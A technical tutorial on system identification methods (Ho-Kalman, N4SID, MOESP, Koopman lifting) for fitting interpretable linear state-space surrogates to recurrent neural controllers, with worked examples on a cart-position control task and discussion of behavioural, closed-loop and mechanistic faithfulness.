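# System identification for interpretable surrogate models of recurrent neural controllers

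## Recurrent controllers, state-space models and surrogates

A recurrent controller, or recurrent policy, is a neural network that chooses actions from a stream of observations and carries a vector of activations, its hidden state, from one time step to the next. Control engineers use the term "plant" for the system being controlled, such as a robot, a chemical process or a simulated pendulum. A trained network often has many thousands of weights and is hard to interpret. One response is to fit a surrogate, a simpler model that stands in for the network. System identification is the branch of control engineering that builds dynamical models from recorded inputs and outputs. It has produced compact models of machines and industrial processes since the late 1950s, and its methods might also reduce a recurrent controller to a few readable equations. It is harder to establish whether those equations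 would describe how the network computes its actions or only which actions it produces.

### Why a controller needs memory

Take a cart of unit mass on a frictionless track. At every time step the controller receives the cart's position p and applies a force a, and the aim is to bring the cart to rest at position zero. The cart also has a velocity v, which no sensor measures. The plant is then

p(t+1) = p(t) + v(t)

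v(t+1) = v(t) + a(t)

Ger and Barak (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments*, use this plant, which control theory calls the double integrator, to study how recurrent networks learn. They include a linear controller without memory, whose force is a fixed multiple σ of the current position. The combined system then has eigenvalues 1 ± √σ. These are the factors by which its basic patterns of motion grow or shrink at each step. If σ is positive, the force pushes the cart away from the target and one eigenvalue exceeds 1. If σ is negative, the force pulls the cart back, but the eigenvalues are a complex pair with magnitude √(1 + |σ|), which also exceeds 1, so the cart overshoots further on every swing. With σ = −0.1, the swings grow by about 5% per step. With σ = 0, there is no force and a moving cart coasts away.

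The controller doesn't receive the velocity, but it can compute it by remembering the previous position, because p(t) − p(t−1) equals the velocity one step ago. The rule a(t) = −0.1 p(t) − 0.5 [p(t) − p(t−1)] brings the cart to rest. More complicated tasks also require memory. In *Recurrent Neural Network Controllers Synthesis with Stability Guarantees for Partially Observed Systems* (2021), a cart balances a pendulum, and the controller receives the cart's position and the pendulum's angle but neither velocity. Heess, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Memory-based control with recurrent neural networks*, add tasks that require memory for other reasons, such as a pole whose unknown length changes from episode to episode, or a target whose position appears only in the first observation.

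In general the best action may depend on the entire history of observations and actions. That history grows without limit, so a practical controller has to summarise it. A designer can do this by hand, for instance by feeding in the last few observations together. Heess and colleagues instead train a recurrent network to form the summary in its hidden state. In Ger and Barak's version, with the symbols adapted, the network's update and readout are

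h(t) = φ(W h(t−1) + m o(t))

a(t) = rᵀ h(t)

In these equations, o(t) is the observation (the cart's position), h is the hidden state, and W, m and r are the recurrent, input and output weights. The function φ, which is the hyperbolic tangent in their networks, is applied to each unit separately. With 100 units, W alone has 10,000 entries. To control the cart, the network must store in h some information about earlier positions and compare it with the current one. The equations don't determine which units store this information or in what form.

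Other recurrent architectures have the same form. In *On Recurrent Neural Networks for learning-based control*, Bonassi, Farina and colleagues (2021) write the common types as two functions of the present state and input, one that computes the next state and one that computes the output. In a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which uses learned gates to regulate what it stores and discards, the state consists of two vectors. Their networks model plants, not controllers, but they share both the form and the difficulty that the states generally have no physical meaning. They describe one exception, a network whose state is a list of past inputs and outputs.

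### The linear state-space model

The simplest model with memory is the linear state-space model. For a controller it reads

z(t+1) = A z(t) + B o(t)

a(t) = C z(t) + D o(t)

where z is the model's internal state and the number of entries in z is the model order. If φ were the identity, the recurrent network above would already have this form: setting z(t) = h(t−1) gives A = W, B = m, C = rᵀW and D = rᵀm. Its order would be 100, though, and the hope behind a surrogate is that two or three state variables do most of the work.

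The matrix B determines how observations enter memory, A how memory changes from one step to the next, and C how memory affects the action. D maps the current observation directly to the current action. An observation made k steps ago contributes C Aᵏ⁻¹ B times its value to the current action.

For the cart, consider a model of order one with A = 0.9, B = 0.1, C = 0.05 and D = −0.06. At each step the state z keeps nine tenths of its old value and adds one tenth of the new position, so it is a running average of past positions. The output can be written as a = −0.01 o − 0.05 (o − z). When the cart moves at constant velocity, z lags behind the present position o by ten times that velocity. The second term therefore acts as a brake of strength 0.5 on the velocity, while the first pulls the cart weakly towards zero. This controller also brings the cart to rest, but slowly.

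The eigenvalues of A determine how long memory lasts. Here A has only one, 0.9, so a fraction 0.9ᵏ of anything stored remains after k steps. The half-life is ln 0.5 / ln 0.9, about 6.6 steps. The time constant, the time for the stored value to fall to 1/e (37%), is −1/ln 0.9, about 9.5 steps. An eigenvalue of 0.99 gives a half-life of 69 steps, and an eigenvalue of exactly 1 means the stored value never decays. For complex eigenvalues, the magnitude also gives the decay, and the angle gives a frequency. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) uses both conversions, dividing the angle by 2π to get the number of cycles per time step.

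A real network is nonlinear, so such readings hold only near some operating point. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) shows how to obtain them from the network's own equations. The networks in the paper classify text, but the same procedure applies to controllers. It첫 finds fixed points, which are hidden states that the update leaves almost unchanged when the input is zero, and then linearizes the update around each one. Each eigenvalue of the resulting matrix corresponds to a mode of memory. Its left eigenvector, multiplied by the input matrix, determines how strongly a given input enters that mode, and its right eigenvector is the direction in the hidden state along which the network stores the input. An input that does not enter any slow mode has no lasting effect, even if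 its immediate effect is large.

### Black, grey and white boxes

Linearising requires access to the weights, whereas system identification usually starts from recorded data. Schoukens and Ljung (2019), in *Nonlinear System Identification*, break the work into data, a set of candidate models, a criterion for choosing among them and a validation step. After validation, the engineer often has to go back and change one of the other three. The usual criterion is the sum of squared differences between recorded and modelled output.

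Candidate models differ in how much the modeller assumes beforehand. A white-box model is derived from first principles and knowledge of the system's internals. A black-box model has a general, flexible structure, and its specifics come entirely from the data. *A Bird's Eye View of Nonlinear System Identification* (2019) uses "grey-box" only for problems in which the modeller has a source of information besides the data. Schoukens and Ljung distinguish several shades between white and black, from "off-white" models, whose physical equations are complete except for some unknown constants, to "slate-grey" models, which are built from linear blocks and fixed nonlinear functions.

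A black-box fit of the cart's controller would fix only the model's order and leave every entry of A, B, C and D free. Subspace identification, a family of methods built on projections and singular value decomposition, does this for linear models. A grey-box fit might assume that the controller pulls towards zero and brakes against a velocity estimate taken from a running average. That leaves three numbers to fit: the strength of the pull, the strength of the braking and the average's rate of forgetting. The advantage is that each number has a known physical meaning, provided the assumption is right. Schoukens and Ljung warn that deficiencies in an assumed physical model can corrupt the estimates of its parameters.

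A trained network is an unusual case on this scale. Its equations and weights are known exactly, so a complete white-box model already exists, but it is too large to understand. Fitting a surrogate is therefore more about finding a shorter description that agrees with the network than about discovering unknown equations, and the surrogate can be checked against the network.

### Fit, prediction and simulation

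The common score for agreement is the fit percentage. In the notation used here, the formula in *From Noise to Knowledge* (2026) is

fit = 100 × (1 − √( Σ (a(t) − â(t))² / Σ (a(t) − ā)² ))

where a(t) is the true output, â(t) the model's output and ā the mean of the true output over the test period. A score of 100% is perfect. At 0% the model does no better than a constant equal to the mean, and MathWorks' *Simulation and Prediction in the App*, part of the documentation for a widely used identification toolbox, points out that the score can fall below zero. The scale is stricter than it looks, since it uses the root of the squared error: a fit of 50% leaves a quarter of the output's variance unexplained, and a fit of 90% leaves one hundredth. With several outputs there are several scores, and *From Noise to Knowledge* reports the worst of them when it gives a single figure.

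A fit percentage means little unless the prediction horizon is given. In one-step prediction, the model computes the next output from measured outputs up to the present. In simulation, it uses the inputs, a starting condition and its own previous outputs. MathWorks' *Simulate and Predict Identified Model Output* illustrates the difference with the model y(t+1) = 0.9 y(t) + 1.5 u(t). Simulated from y(0) = 0 with inputs 2, 1 and 4, the model gives 3, 4.2 and 9.78. For prediction, a measured output of 16 and an input of 12 give 32.4 for the next step, and the step after that uses a new measured output. Prediction k steps ahead lies between the two and becomes simulation when k is infinite.

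Simulation is a harder test than one-step prediction because errors accumulate. In an example from Schoukens and Ljung, the true system adds a small constant c at every step and the model omits it. The one-step prediction is always wrong by c, while the simulation is wrong by ct after t steps. They add that when sampling is fast, even a very simple linear model often predicts one step ahead well. If a controller's force changes little from step to step, repeating the last force would score highly on one-step prediction without modelling how the controller turns observations into actions. The same model can thus have two different fit values, and MathWorks' *resolve fit value differences between model identification and compare* explains why its software reports them.

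### What a study may be modelling

Studies that fit a dynamical model "to a controller" differ in what they model. Some model the policy alone, with observations as input and actions as output. For the first-order controller above, a perfect model of the policy has a single eigenvalue, 0.9.

Others model the closed loop, in which the controller's actions change the plant and thereby what the controller later observes. Ger and Barak stack the plant's state and the network's hidden state into one vector with one update matrix. *Dynamical System Optimization* (2025) does the same for nonlinear systems, adding a recurrent network's activations to the physical state variables. Disturbances are the combined system's only input, and its eigenvalues differ from the controller's. Joining the order-one controller to the cart gives a system with three state variables, whose eigenvalues are 0.983 and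 a complex pair of magnitude 0.988. Its slowest motion takes about 56 steps to halve. Using that figure as the controller's memory would overstate it more than eightfold.

Another option is to model the plant under the policy's control, with actions as input and observations as output. Such a model describes the cart rather than the network, but it still depends on the policy, which determines the states and actions in the recorded data. *Koopman-based surrogate modeling for reinforcement-learning-control of Rayleigh-Benard convection* (2026) examines this dependence for a fluid heated from below, training one plant model on random actions and another on the actions of a policy that is learning at the same time.

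### Three grades of faithfulness

A surrogate can be faithful to a network in more than one sense, and the three names used below are labels of convenience. A surrogate is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network for the same inputs. Much work on surrogates aims at this. For example, *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out to approximate the behaviour of a recurrent policy with a second network built to emulate a finite-state machine.

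Closed-loop faithfulness means that the plant behaves the same way when the surrogate replaces the network. It needs its own test because each small error in an action moves the plant and so changes the next observation. Suppose a surrogate for the order-one controller drops the memory and keeps only a = −0.01 o. Its actions are exactly right whenever the cart has stood still for a while, but when it controls a moving cart, the cart's swings grow by half a percent per step and double in about 140 steps. *ORCAID* (2026), which builds surrogates for policies without memory, accordingly measures both how well a surrogate performs the task and how close its actions come to the original's. *Learning practically stabilizing output-feedback nonlinear controllers* (2026) trains eight surrogates of an expert controller and keeps the one with the smallest error on fresh closed-loop trajectories.

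Mechanistic faithfulness means that the surrogate's states and updates correspond to states and updates inside the network, and that the correspondence holds under intervention. In the order-one model, adding 1 to z changes the next action by 0.05, and if the observations stay as recorded, the change halves every 6.6 steps. If the model is mechanistically faithful to a given network, a corresponding push along some direction in the network's hidden state has the same effect, with the same decay. A network might instead produce identical actions from several separate stores that fade at different rates but sum to the right total. The surrogate would then predict the actions correctly but misrepresent the network's memory. Schoukens and Ljung note more generally that several models can represent the same input-output data, and that telling them apart may require measuring an internal signal.

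An engineer who only wants a controller that takes less computation can stop at closed-loop faithfulness. Someone who inspects a network usually has other questions, such as what it keeps track of, why it failed on a particular occasion, or what it would do in a situation that no test included. Sivaranjani, Shi and colleagues (2025) observe in *Control-Oriented System Identification* that when a control design built on a black-box model fails, the root cause is often unclear and the designer falls back on trial and error. A surrogate that matches only the outputs can have the same problem. Its 0.9 describes the network only if something in the hidden state actually fades at that rate.

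## Theory: recovering a linear model from a controller's inputs and outputs

Building a state-space surrogate requires estimating the matrices A, B, C and D from a recording that contains only the controller's observations and actions. System identification normally solves this problem for plants, which take in actions, update an internal state and produce observations. Fox and Boots (2013) pointed out in *Learning Dynamic Policies from Demonstration* that a policy has the same structure, with observations as inputs and actions as outputs. An algorithm for identifying plants can therefore run on a policy's recordings if the two signals are swapped.

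Fox and Boots call this relationship a duality. Simulating a plant corresponds to running a policy, predicting its observations corresponds to forecasting an agent's actions, and identifying it corresponds to learning from demonstration, in which a program learns to imitate an expert from recorded behaviour. Imitation methods often fit a reactive policy, which maps only the last few observations to an action. Fox and Boots instead fitted policies with memory, to a robot driving a slot car and to a tethered hawkmoth rather than to neural networks.

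### From a Kalman filter to a policy model

The duality holds exactly in linear-quadratic-Gaussian control, where the plant is linear, the noise is Gaussian and the cost function is quadratic. The best controller consists of a Kalman filter, which estimates the plant's state from noisy observations, and a gain matrix, which turns the estimate into an action.

Let Aₚ, Bₚ and Cₚ be the plant's matrices, and let x(t) be the filter's estimate of the plant's state just before the observation o(t) arrives. The filter's update is

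x(t+1) = Aₚ x(t) + Bₚ a(t) + K [o(t) − Cₚ x(t)]

The bracket is the innovation, the difference between the actual observation and the expected one. The Kalman gain K determines how far the innovation shifts the estimate. The control law is

a(t) = −L x(t), with L = (R + BₚᵀVBₚ)⁻¹ BₚᵀVAₚ

where R contains the cost of actions and V is the matrix of the quadratic function that assigns each state its total future cost. Inserting the control law into the filter removes a(t) from the right-hand side:

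x(t+1) = (Aₚ − K Cₚ − Bₚ L) x(t) + K o(t)

This is a state-space model with the observation as input and the action as output. In the notation for surrogates, A = Aₚ − KCₚ − BₚL, B = K, C = −L and D = 0. D is zero because the action at time t depends only on earlier observations.

Fox and Boots also allow the executed action to differ from −Lx(t) by an amount v(t), for instance because the expert's hand is unsteady. If the filter receives the executed action, the update gains a term Bₚv(t), so Bₚ has the same role in the policy model as K has in the plant model. A trained network that outputs its action without random sampling has v = 0.

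Nothing in the substitution depends on K and L being optimal. Any linear filter combined with any linear feedback gives a model of this form. For the cart on its track, whose state is position and velocity, take K = [0.9; 0.2] and L = [0.06, 0.5], where a semicolon separates rows. Then

A = [0.1, 1; −0.26, 0.5]

The controller's eigenvalues are 0.3 ± 0.47i, with magnitude 0.56. They match none of the eigenvalues of the plant (both 1), the filter's error dynamics (0.6 and 0.5) or the closed loop (0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5).

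### Policies with fewer states than the plant

A policy may need much less state than a full model of its surroundings. A camera image can require a large model to reproduce, while the action depends on a few features of the scene. Fox and Boots express this as a projection. Let V now stand for a matrix with orthonormal columns, one for each state variable that the smaller model keeps. Their condition is that the projection leaves the action unchanged:

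C x(t) = C V Vᵀ x(t)

The smaller policy has the state z = Vᵀx and the matrices VᵀAV, VᵀB and CV.

The condition covers the readout, but the smaller update also requires that the discarded directions don't influence the kept ones later, so VᵀA must equal VᵀAVVᵀ. The cart has a single action, so C is a single row, and a V with one column along that row always satisfies the readout condition. That condition alone would therefore allow a model with one state variable for any policy with one action. For a position reading of 1 followed by zeros, the resulting order-one model of the cart's controller outputs −0.154 and then −0.090. The real controller outputs −0.154 and then +0.050, because the return to zero resembles a motion that it has to brake.

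A reduction is possible if, for example, a lamp swings beside the track and a separate sensor measures it. The policy can drop the lamp's state variables because the cost function ignores the lamp and the filter doesn't use the lamp's sensor to estimate the cart's state. If one sensor instead measures the sum of the cart's and the lamp's positions, the filter must track the lamp to subtract its position. The policy then needs the lamp's state variables even though its actions don't control the lamp.

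Direct identification of the policy can exploit such a reduction. The indirect route identifies the plant, infers the expert's cost function and then solves for the controller. Fox and Boots warn that errors in each step can compound in the next. The indirect route also uses data on parts of the plant that don't affect the policy. Fox and Boots propose running N4SID, a standard subspace algorithm, on the policy's records with the roles of actions and observations swapped.

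### Recovering a model from a single pulse

The noise-free case is small enough to work by hand. Start a controller with an empty memory, give it an observation of 1 for one time step and zeros afterwards, and record its actions. Suppose there is no immediate response, so that D = 0, and the next four actions are

−0.2, −0.34, −0.308, −0.2536

This is the start of the controller's impulse response. The response after k steps, h(k), equals C Aᵏ⁻¹ B. The Ho-Kalman algorithm arranges these numbers in a Hankel matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is h(i + j − 1):

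H = [−0.2, −0.34; −0.34, −0.308]

Each entry of H is the product of CAⁱ⁻¹ and Aʲ⁻¹B. H is therefore the product of a tall matrix with the rows C, CA, … and a wide matrix with the columns B, AB, … . If the model has n state variables, the tall matrix has n columns and the wide one n rows, so the rank of H can't exceed n. *TimeCluster with PCA is Equivalent to Subspace Identification of Linear Dynamical Systems* (2025) states the classical result that the rank equals the order when there is no noise and the matrix is large enough.

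Here the determinant is (−0.2)(−0.308) − (−0.34)² = −0.054. It isn't zero, so the order is at least 2. To find A, shift every entry one step later:

H′ = [−0.34, −0.308; −0.308, −0.2536]

The shifted matrix has the same two factors with one A between them. Multiplying H′ by the inverse of H cancels the wide factor and leaves A in a different coordinate system:

H′H⁻¹ = [0, 1; −0.16, 1]

The matrix has trace 1.0 and determinant 0.16, so its eigenvalues solve λ² − λ + 0.16 = 0 and are 0.8 and 0.2. The model reproduces all four responses when A is this matrix, B is the first column of H, and C = [1, 0].

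The same numbers can be written more simply as h(k) = −0.5 × 0.8ᵏ⁻¹ + 0.3 × 0.2ᵏ⁻¹. The first component has a half-life of about three steps. The second has the opposite sign and nearly vanishes after two steps, which explains why the response grows before it fades.

Four responses aren't enough to establish that the order is exactly 2, because an order-2 model fits any four numbers whose 2 by 2 Hankel determinant isn't zero. The fifth response is the first that can test the model, which predicts −0.20432. If the controller produces that value, the 3 by 3 Hankel matrix has determinant zero.

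### Subspace identification from ordinary recordings

Recorded observations rarely consist of a single pulse. Every action mixes responses to many earlier observations, and the memory at the start of the recording is usually unknown. Subspace identification separates these contributions. Over a window of three steps, the state-space equations give

a(t) = C z(t) + D o(t)

a(t+1) = CA z(t) + CB o(t) + D o(t+1)

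a(t+2) = CA² z(t) + CAB o(t) + CB o(t+1) + D o(t+2)

Each action is the sum of a term from the state at the start of the window and terms from the observations inside it. Now place many such windows side by side, one column for each starting time. The stacked actions form a matrix Y and the stacked observations a matrix U, and both are block Hankel matrices, which means that the entries repeat along the diagonals and may themselves be vectors. The equations become

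Y = Γ Z + T U

The columns of Z are the unknown starting states. T contains D, CB, CAB and so on. The extended observability matrix Γ has the rows C, CA, CA² and so on. *Subspace Identification with Multiple Data Records* (Holcomb and Bitmead, 2017) solves this equation in four steps, following the MOESP (multivariable output-error state space) family of algorithms.

The initial step removes the observations inside the window. Multiplying Y from the right by

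Π = I − Uᵀ(UUᵀ)⁻¹U

amounts to regressing every row of Y on the rows of U and keeping the residuals. Since UΠ = 0, what remains is YΠ = ΓZΠ. All its columns are combinations of the n columns of Γ, however long the window is.

The next step is a singular value decomposition of YΠ, which splits the matrix into perpendicular directions and assigns each a non-negative strength, called its singular value. If the data are noise-free and varied enough, exactly n singular values are nonzero. The corresponding left singular vectors, suitably scaled, estimate Γ.

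The top block row of the estimated Γ gives C. Γ without its top block row (CA, CA², …) equals Γ without its bottom block row (C, CA, …) multiplied on the right by A. This property is called shift invariance, and we can use it to solve for A by least squares.

Once A and C are fixed, each action is a linear function of B, D and the starting state, so solving another least-squares problem gives all three.

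Holcomb and Bitmead test the steps on a noise-free system whose order, two, they take as known, with A = [0.9, 0.2; 0, 0.8]. From 11 pairs of inputs and outputs, the algorithm returns the matrix [0.9428, 1.0603; −0.0058, 0.7572]. The entries differ from the original, but the trace is still 1.70 and the determinant 0.72, so the eigenvalues are still 0.9 and 0.8, and the algorithm has recovered the same system in different coordinates. *Finite Sample Analysis of Subspace Identification for Stochastic Systems* (2025) also notes, for noisy systems that have only outputs, that the data determine the matrices only up to a similarity transformation, which is a change of coordinates in the state. An analyst can therefore interpret the eigenvalues directly, but not the individual entries of A.

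The 11 pairs came from three separate records. Policy data are usually divided too, into short episodes with a memory reset between them. Holcomb and Bitmead show that the windows can come from separate recordings, as long as no window crosses a break. For a system of order n with m inputs, the method needs at least mℓ + n windows of ℓ steps each. A policy with four observations as inputs and three state variables would need at least 23 windows of five steps, and noisy data require many more.

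### Past data, N4SID and MOESP

With noise, the residuals in YΠ contain more than the effect of the starting state. Practical algorithms therefore use a second window, placed before the first. Mercère (2013), in *Regression techniques for subspace-based black-box state-space system identification*, derives it from the Kalman filter. The filter's state at time t is a linear combination of the last p inputs and outputs, plus a remainder from older data that shrinks as p grows. If P contains the past observations and actions for every window, the equation becomes

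Y = M P + T U + noise

M is the product of Γ and the matrix that computes the state from past data. Its rank is n, because the past can influence future actions only through the n numbers in the state. Future noise is uncorrelated with past data, so a least-squares regression of Y on P and U gives an estimate of M that improves as the recording gets longer. Noise generally gives this estimate full rank, and truncating its singular value decomposition reduces the rank to n.

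N4SID (numerical algorithms for subspace state-space system identification) and MOESP share this core. Mercère shows that both can start from the same least-squares estimate of M but apply different weights before the singular value decomposition. *Fast Randomized Subspace System Identification for Large I/O Data* (2023) summarises how they differ afterwards. MOESP takes the left factor, Γ, and obtains A and C by shift invariance and B and D by a separate regression. N4SID takes the right factor, which estimates the state at every time step. It then obtains A, B, C and D together by regressing the next state and the current action on the current state and observation.

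N4SID is convenient for studying a network because it produces a state sequence that the analyst can plot beside the hidden state recorded over the same steps. Any resemblance needs further testing, since N4SID computes its states from observations and actions alone.

Neither method searches over parameters by trial and error, so neither can get stuck in a poor local optimum. Mercère adds that both handle many inputs and outputs as easily as one, but that prior knowledge is hard to include because they don't minimise an explicit overall objective function. For example, an analyst who suspects that a controller estimates velocity can't easily require N4SID to reserve a state variable for it.

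### Choosing the order

With real data no singular value is exactly zero, so the analyst must decide which to keep. Analysts usually look for a gap between a few large values and many small ones of similar size. *TimeCluster with PCA is Equivalent to Subspace Identification of Linear Dynamical Systems* describes a fixed threshold instead. *Spectral learning of Bernoulli linear dynamical systems models* (2023) gives a common rule of thumb, which is to build a large Hankel matrix and then inspect its singular values to choose a smaller size.

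Keeping too few state variables can give a misleading eigenvalue, as the hand-worked controller shows. The singular values of its 2 by 2 Hankel matrix are 0.598 and 0.090. An analyst who took the smaller one for noise would keep a single state variable, and the Ho-Kalman formula would then give an eigenvalue of 0.993. That would suggest a half-life of about 100 steps, but the controller's slower component has a half-life of three. Most of the error comes from the short window, which covers only the part of the response that rises and levels off. With an unlimited window, the same truncation gives 0.857, a half-life of 4.5 steps, which is much closer but still not an eigenvalue of the controller.

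Small singular values can also belong to real dynamics in noise-free data. In Holcomb and Bitmead's example, the matrix of stacked inputs and outputs has five singular values between 10.6 and 0.022. All five count towards the rank that the method requires, but modest noise would hide the smallest, which is almost 500 times smaller than the largest.

A singular value measures how strongly a direction in the state connects past data to future actions in the recording. A memory that the controller hardly used in the recorded episodes will have a small singular value, however important it is elsewhere. Choosing the model's order therefore partly determines which behaviour the surrogate will cover.

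### Conditions for consistency

An estimator is consistent if its result converges to the true value as the data grow. For subspace methods on data without feedback, Mercère lists the assumptions that lead to this result:

- The system is linear, its matrices don't change over time, and it has no superfluous state variables.
- All eigenvalues of A have magnitude below 1, and so do those of the corresponding Kalman predictor.
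- The noise has zero mean and is independent of the input.
- The input varies enough for the regressions to have a unique solution.
- Both windows are at least as long as the order, and the past window is long enough for the remainder from older data to be negligible.

In theory, the past window has to grow without limit. In practice, a short window biases the estimates and a long one increases their variance, so analysts use statistical criteria to balance the two.

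Some of these conditions are easy for a controller to meet. For the linear-quadratic-Gaussian policy, the predictor's matrix is A + BₚL, which equals Aₚ − KCₚ, the matrix that governs the filter's error. A working Kalman filter makes this matrix stable, so the condition on the predictor holds automatically. Mercère shows that the state of a deterministic linear controller is an exact function of the last n inputs and outputs, so such a controller doesn't need a long past window.

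Sivaranjani and colleagues mention controllers that store accumulated tracking error. This memory never decays, so A has an eigenvalue of exactly 1 and the stability condition also fails. The algebra for the noise-free case still works, but the standard proof for noisy data no longer applies. Independence between noise and input is a more general problem, because a policy in closed loop receives observations that depend on its earlier actions. Mercère reports that standard N4SID and MOESP estimates are then biased. Fox and Boots write that the consistency proofs for plants still hold for controllers. They do hold after the exchange of signals, but only if the policy data meet the proofs' assumptions.

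### Nonlinear networks and lifted models

A trained recurrent network violates the assumption of linearity. In a table comparing identification methods, Hefny, Downey and Gordon (2018), in *An Efficient, Expressive and Local Minima-Free Method for Learning Controlled Dynamical Systems*, rate N4SID as consistent and scalable but unable to represent nonlinear systems. N4SID still returns four matrices when applied to a nonlinear network, but there are no true matrices for them to converge to, and their values depend on the range of observations in the recording. A tanh unit is nearly linear for small inputs and saturates for large ones, so gentle and violent episodes can yield different eigenvalues from the same weights.

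One remedy keeps the linear model but enlarges its state, which practitioners call lifting. The simplest way is to stack delayed observations and actions. With four observations, one action and ten delays, the stacked state has 50 entries. A singular value decomposition can then compress this state.

Koopman methods add nonlinear functions of the state. The Koopman operator advances functions of a system's state by one time step, and it acts linearly on them even when the system is nonlinear. The operator generally needs infinitely many functions, but occasionally a few are enough. Consider a controller with two memory variables:

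z₁(t+1) = 0.5 z₁(t) + o(t)

z₂(t+1) = 0.9 z₂(t) + z₁(t)²

We can define a third variable w = z₁². As long as the observations are zero, w(t+1) = 0.25 w(t), and the three variables form an exactly linear system with eigenvalues 0.5, 0.9 and 0.25. The eigenvalue 0.25 is the square of 0.5 and doesn't correspond to a third memory in the controller, so an analyst who counted the eigenvalues would overestimate the number of memories.

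Observations cause a further difficulty. When o(t) isn't zero, the update of the third variable becomes

w(t+1) = 0.25 w(t) + z₁(t) o(t) + o(t)²

The model can treat o² as an additional input, but a linear state-space model cannot include z₁o, because it is a product of state and input. A bilinear model can include it, but has more parameters and is harder to interpret. Since a controller responds to inputs all the time, a lifted linear model of it is usually an approximation, even if the lifting would be exact for the same network without input.

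Dynamic mode decomposition with control is a regression that often supplies the matrices for such models. It requires recorded states, or lifted states computed from the record. The analyst collects the states in a matrix X, the states one step later in X′ and the inputs in U, and solves

X′ ≈ A X + B U

by least squares, usually after a singular value decomposition has discarded weak directions. For example, suppose that a single state variable moves from 0 to 0.2 under an input of 2, and from 0.2 to 0.28 under an input of 1. The first transition gives B = 0.1 and the second then gives A = 0.9. N4SID ends with a similar regression but has to estimate the states beforehand. For recorded hidden states there is also a combination of the two approaches, Subspace DMDc.

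Hefny and colleagues handle the nonlinearity differently. The state in their plant models encodes the predicted distribution of the next few observations for every possible sequence of the next few actions. They represent observations and actions by random Fourier features, which are randomly chosen sinusoidal functions. One regression estimates the state from features of the past. Another learns a linear map from the state to a prediction over a slightly longer window. A fixed nonlinear rule, similar to Bayes' rule, then updates the state using the latest action and observation. All the learned parts are linear, so the procedure has no local optima, but the complete update is nonlinear. They note that the projection step of classical subspace identification is a special case of the first regression.

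Their theoretical guarantee requires enough exploration and data from a "blind" policy, whose actions don't depend on the observations. When the policy is the system being modelled, inputs and outputs swap roles, so the observations must not depend on the policy's actions. This is rarely possible with a plant in operation, but an analyst with a copy of a trained network can feed it any sequence of observations. The guarantee is also weaker than for a linear system, because the estimates converge only to within an approximation error that depends on the number of features.

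The same kind of model can form part of a policy. In *Recurrent Predictive State Policy Networks*, Hefny, Marinho and colleagues (2018) use a predictive-state filter as the recurrent part of a controller and a feedforward network to turn its state into actions. Regression initialises the filter, and gradient descent then trains the whole controller. The filter's state starts with a statistical meaning that an ordinary network's hidden state lacks, and the training objective includes prediction error to encourage the state to keep that meaning. This is an alternative to fitting a surrogate after training, but it doesn't help with a network already trained in the usual way.

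Lifting increases the model order. Three state variables have 19 distinct polynomial terms up to degree three, and ten have 285. The hidden state of a network with 100 units has 5,150 terms up to degree two. A linear model of that size would have more than 26 million entries in A, compared with 10,000 recurrent weights in the network it replaces. Discarding small singular values reduces the number of state variables again, but each remaining variable mixes many of the original functions and is no easier to interpret than a hidden unit.

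## Theory: what inputs and outputs cannot reveal

Subspace identification can reproduce a linear controller's behaviour exactly without determining what the controller's memory contains. Some of this ambiguity remains however long and clean the recording is. The rest depends on which observations the network received, so an analyst with access to the network can reduce it by choosing those observations well.

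### The choice of coordinates

Take any linear state-space model and define new state variables q = Tz, where T is an invertible matrix. Substituting z = T⁻¹q gives

q(t+1) = TAT⁻¹ q(t) + TB o(t)

a(t) = CT⁻¹ q(t) + D o(t)

The response after k steps is now (CT⁻¹)(TAT⁻¹)ᵏ⁻¹(TB). Each T⁻¹ cancels with the adjacent T, leaving CAᵏ⁻¹B as before. Each of these similarity transformations changes the matrices but not the outputs, so no experiment on inputs and outputs can distinguish one set of matrices from another.

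The hand-worked controller with the impulse response −0.5 × 0.8ᵏ⁻¹ + 0.3 × 0.2ᵏ⁻¹ has, among many others, these two exact models:

A = [0.8, 0; 0, 0.2], B = [1; 1], C = [−0.5, 0.3]

A = [0, 1; −0.16, 1], B = [−0.2; −0.34], C = [1, 0]

The matrix T = [−0.5, 0.3; −0.4, 0.06] converts the first model into the second. In the first model, the state variables are a slow and a fast memory of past observations. In the second, they are the current action and the action that will follow if the current observation is zero. Both models fit perfectly, so one analyst could conclude that the network remembers the past at two rates, and another that it holds a short plan of its next moves. The same freedom to choose T exists for the linear-quadratic-Gaussian controller, where setting T to the cost matrix V turns an estimate of the plant's state into half the gradient of the future cost.

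The entries of A, the relative sizes of the state variables, and the angles between directions in the state all depend on the choice of coordinates. A zero in A therefore doesn't show that two memories inside the network are unconnected.

This also complicates comparisons between two fitted models. *InputDSA* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2025) compares input-driven systems by finding the rotation or reflection that best aligns one model's B, AB, A²B and so on with the other's. It excludes other transformations because they would change how strongly inputs move the state in different directions. But the squared entries of B and AB add up to 2.68 in one of the models above and 0.37 in the other, and rotations and reflections can't change these sums. The measure would therefore report a difference between two exact models of the same controller. To avoid this, the analyst has to fit both systems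 with the same convention for scaling the state.

A convention, such as always making A diagonal, makes results reproducible but doesn't show which coordinates the network uses. Finding those coordinates requires further information. An analyst can either record the hidden state and regress it on the fitted state, which locates each fitted variable in the network's activations, or assume a structure in advance and fit a grey-box model. The problem is larger for nonlinear models because T can be any invertible function. Huang and colleagues note that such a function preserves the number and type of fixed points but not distances or angles.

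### States that leave no trace

Suppose that A is diagonal, with decay factors λᵢ, input weights bᵢ and output weights cᵢ. The response after k steps is then

h(k) = Σ cᵢ bᵢ λᵢᵏ⁻¹

If either bᵢ or cᵢ is zero, the corresponding term vanishes for every k. For example, a network might contain three memories:

z₁(t+1) = 0.9 z₁(t) + o(t)

z₂(t+1) = 0.7 z₂(t) + o(t)

z₃(t+1) = 0.5 z₃(t)

a(t) = z₁(t) + z₃(t)

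If all three memories start at zero, the impulse response is 0.9ᵏ⁻¹, and a first-order model reproduces it exactly. The second memory stores observations but doesn't affect the action. No observation changes the third, so it affects the action only if an episode starts with a nonzero z₃, and that effect fades within a few steps.

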